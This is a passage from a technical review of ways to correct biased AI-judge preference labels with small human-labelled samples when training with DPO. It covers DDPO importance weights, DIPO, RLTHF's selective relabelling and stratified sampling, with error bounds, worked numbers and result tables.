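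A test with random model labels shows that the added variance can hurt performance. When half of the model labels were wrong, the corrected SD1.5 policy scored 21.65 and the uncorrected one 21.56, both below the 21.76 of the policy trained on the 1,250 human labels alone. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* therefore does not claim that the correction is harmless in small samples.

### Human and model pairs from different sources

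Developers often have human labels for an older model's responses and want to train on new ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* adapts the correction to this case in a method called DDPO. Its loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{model pairs}} \ell(q,\hat z) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w\,\big[\ell(q,\hat z) - \ell(q,z)\big]$$

The second sum estimates the judge's bias, and the weight $w$ makes the human-labelled pairs count as if they came from the new source:

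$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

If the new model is three times as likely as the old one to write the first response and twice as likely to write the second, the pair has a weight of 3 × 2 = 6. For long texts, the weights can become extreme. A new model that gives each word just 2 percent more probability than the old one is about 50 times as likely to write a given 200-word response, and a pair of such responses has a weight of more than 2,700. A few pairs could then largely determine the correction. The formula adjusts only for the responses, so the prompts must still come from the same population.

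The paper proves that the policy's shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat w - w\|\right)$$

Here $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, and $\|\hat w - w\|$ is the error in the estimated weights. The constant $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the reference model's probability for any response. It is tiny for long texts, so the bound's form is useful but its numerical value is not.

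The middle term comes from the human sample, and it shrinks as the judge improves. At a disagreement rate of 20 percent, 1,000 human labels give the same middle term as 5,000 would if $\nu$ were 1. But in the simple case of estimating an evenly split preference, those 1,000 labels are worth at most 1,250 ordinary human labels, because a human label has a variance of 0.25 and the difference between a human label and a model label has a variance of 0.20. At 40 percent disagreement, the difference has a variance of 0.40, so the correction at full strength is noisier than the human labels alone. Where people disagree among themselves, $\nu$ cannot fall to zero even for a perfect judge.

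The same paper's second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the reference model's, and corrects that estimate with the human pairs. One term in its error bound is the product of the judge's error and the error in modelling where the human pairs came from, so the term is small if either error is small. Statisticians call this double robustness. But DIPO needs new responses and new verdicts from the judge throughout training, so it is not an offline method.

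### Results with text

In most of the DDPO experiments, the researchers made the "AI" labels by reversing 40 percent of the true labels at random. They then restored the true labels on a random 20 percent of pairs. Another experiment took its AI labels from an actual model, the small Qwen3-1.7B, and used the larger Qwen3-30B in place of human judges. The two models agreed on 62 percent of pairs. The policies were small language models, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

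The table gives win rates against the initial model for sentiment and against reference responses for the other tasks. The summary and dialogue figures are for nearly deterministic output.

| Task | Source of wrong labels | Uncorrected | Corrected | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
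| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Weaker judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With random flips, the correction recovered 77 to 92 percent of the difference between uncorrected mixing and all true labels. With the weaker judge, it recovered 60 percent. Random flips do not reproduce a judge's bias, so the last row is the most relevant to real model labels. Even there, a language model from the same family as the judge stood in for people and also scored the final policies. In the sentiment task, the "human" labels came from gpt-4o-mini.

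The experiments also don't include a policy trained only on the 20 percent of true labels. Labels with 40 percent random flips have a correlation of 0.2 with the true ones, so by the formula for averages they would increase the value of the human sample by about 3 percent. Most of the improvement over uncorrected mixing may therefore come from limiting the damage from the model labels, which a developer could also do by discarding them.

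### Conditions on the human sample

The proof that the corrected loss is unbiased assumes that the human-labelled pairs are representative. If people label only short answers, for example, their labels cannot reveal a judge's errors on long ones. One of the image experiments may have had this problem. The researchers kept the 1,250 human labels fixed and added more and more pairs that PickScore had ranked lower. The corrected policy improved slightly up to about 39,000 added pairs and did worse at about 99,000. Training with human labels also gave worse results as the pairs got worse, so their lower quality explains part of the decline. But the judge's errors on the clean pairs probably also differed from its errors on the rest.

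The judge must not be trained on the human labels used to measure its errors. Suppose a reward model memorises 1,000 human labels and is right on 80 percent of other pairs. It makes no mistakes on the 1,000 pairs, so the estimated error is zero and the correction does nothing about the 20 percent of wrong labels elsewhere. In the image experiments, the correction raised PickScore by only 0.05 points with labels from the policy's own self-training, compared with 0.20 points with labels from Qwen2.5-VL. A developer who has to train the reward model on the same human data can use one part for training and the other for measuring errors.

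The people who label the sample also need to judge independently of the model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators could consult language models such as GPT-4o, and language models checked some pairs in batches beforehand. This speeds up the work, but annotators who see a model's judgment first may repeat its mistakes, which would make the measured error too low.

### Sending selected pairs to people

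Another use of a small human budget is to replace the model labels that are most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method that does this in rounds:

1. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs, and the method ranks them by how far the labelled winner is ahead of the loser.
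3. Where the labelled winner is far behind, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the next pairs up the ranking.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the model labels it has most reason to trust.

The final reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO. The researchers used human labels for 6 percent of the pairs in Anthropic's chat comparisons and 7 percent of those in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. The next table gives the trained policies' win rates against the initial model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o supplied the model labels for these results.

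| Labels | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Model labels and randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than full human labelling. Xu and colleagues attribute this to leaving noisy pairs out of the reward model's training data. The reward model's accuracy on chat rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. Annotator disagreement in this dataset limits accuracy on individual votes to 75 percent, so the test labels were probably cleaner than ordinary votes.

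The random-selection version differs from the full method in more than the choice of pairs, because it simply adds human labels to the unfiltered model labels. In a separate test on chat, the full method reached 87.7 percent accuracy after five rounds. Without repeating the human labels or filtering the model labels, it reached only 75.8 percent, compared with 75.7 percent with no human labels at all. Choosing the right pairs therefore added almost nothing without repetition and filtering. The trial did not include a random human sample with a correction like DeDPO's.

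*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to robotics. A fast vision-language model labels pairs of clips by how well each clip matches a description of the task. The method reverses a label if the reward model gives the labelled winner less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being preferred, keeps labels that are plausible under the reward model, and sends some of the pairs in between to a preference oracle. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it matched a standard method with 50 to 80 percent fewer oracle answers. Choosing the oracle's pairs at random gave worse results, though that version also dropped the filtering. The method trained its policies online rather than on a fixed dataset.

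Both methods look for doubtful labels, but some of those pairs will be near ties, on which one person's answer carries little information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* instead gave priority to pairs with an objective, uncontroversial answer. Both methods can also miss confident mistakes, because a reward model trained on a biased judge's labels picks up the same bias and the wrong labels look reliable. RLTHF asks people about a few of the pairs that seem safest, fewer than 0.1 percent of the data. That would expose a judge that had misunderstood the task, but probably not a bias that affects one pair in fifty.

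### Selection and correction together

Selected pairs are not a random sample, so a developer cannot put them into the corrected loss without adjustment. Suppose a model judge labels 3,000 pairs with high confidence and gets 10 percent wrong, and labels 1,000 pairs with low confidence and gets 40 percent wrong. Having people relabel the 1,000 low-confidence pairs fixes 400 mistakes and leaves the other 300 undetected. If the developer then treated those 1,000 pairs as a random sample, the estimated error rate would be 40 percent instead of 17.5 percent (700 of 4,000), and the correction would be far too strong.

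The correction is unbiased again if the developer chooses each pair with a known, nonzero probability and divides its correction by that probability. For example, people could label 800 of the doubtful pairs and 200 of the confident ones, chosen at random within each group. The target formula would then multiply corrections by 1.25 for doubtful pairs and 15 for confident ones, instead of by 4 for every pair. People would still repair 320 of the doubtful labels directly. However, favoring doubtful pairs to repair more labels makes the estimated error rate less precise. Its standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a purely random sample of 1,000, because only 200 answers represent the 3,000 confident pairs. The most precise estimate from 1,000 answers would come from labeling about 650 confident pairs and 350 doubtful ones.

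Carefully selecting which comparisons humans label can also reduce the number of labels needed for evaluation. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) used reward models to help decide which Chatbot Arena comparisons needed a human label. This method needed 37 to 48 percent fewer labels than random selection to produce equally precise estimates. The test concerned evaluation rather than training, and *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* leaves the adaptive choice of human labels for training to future work.
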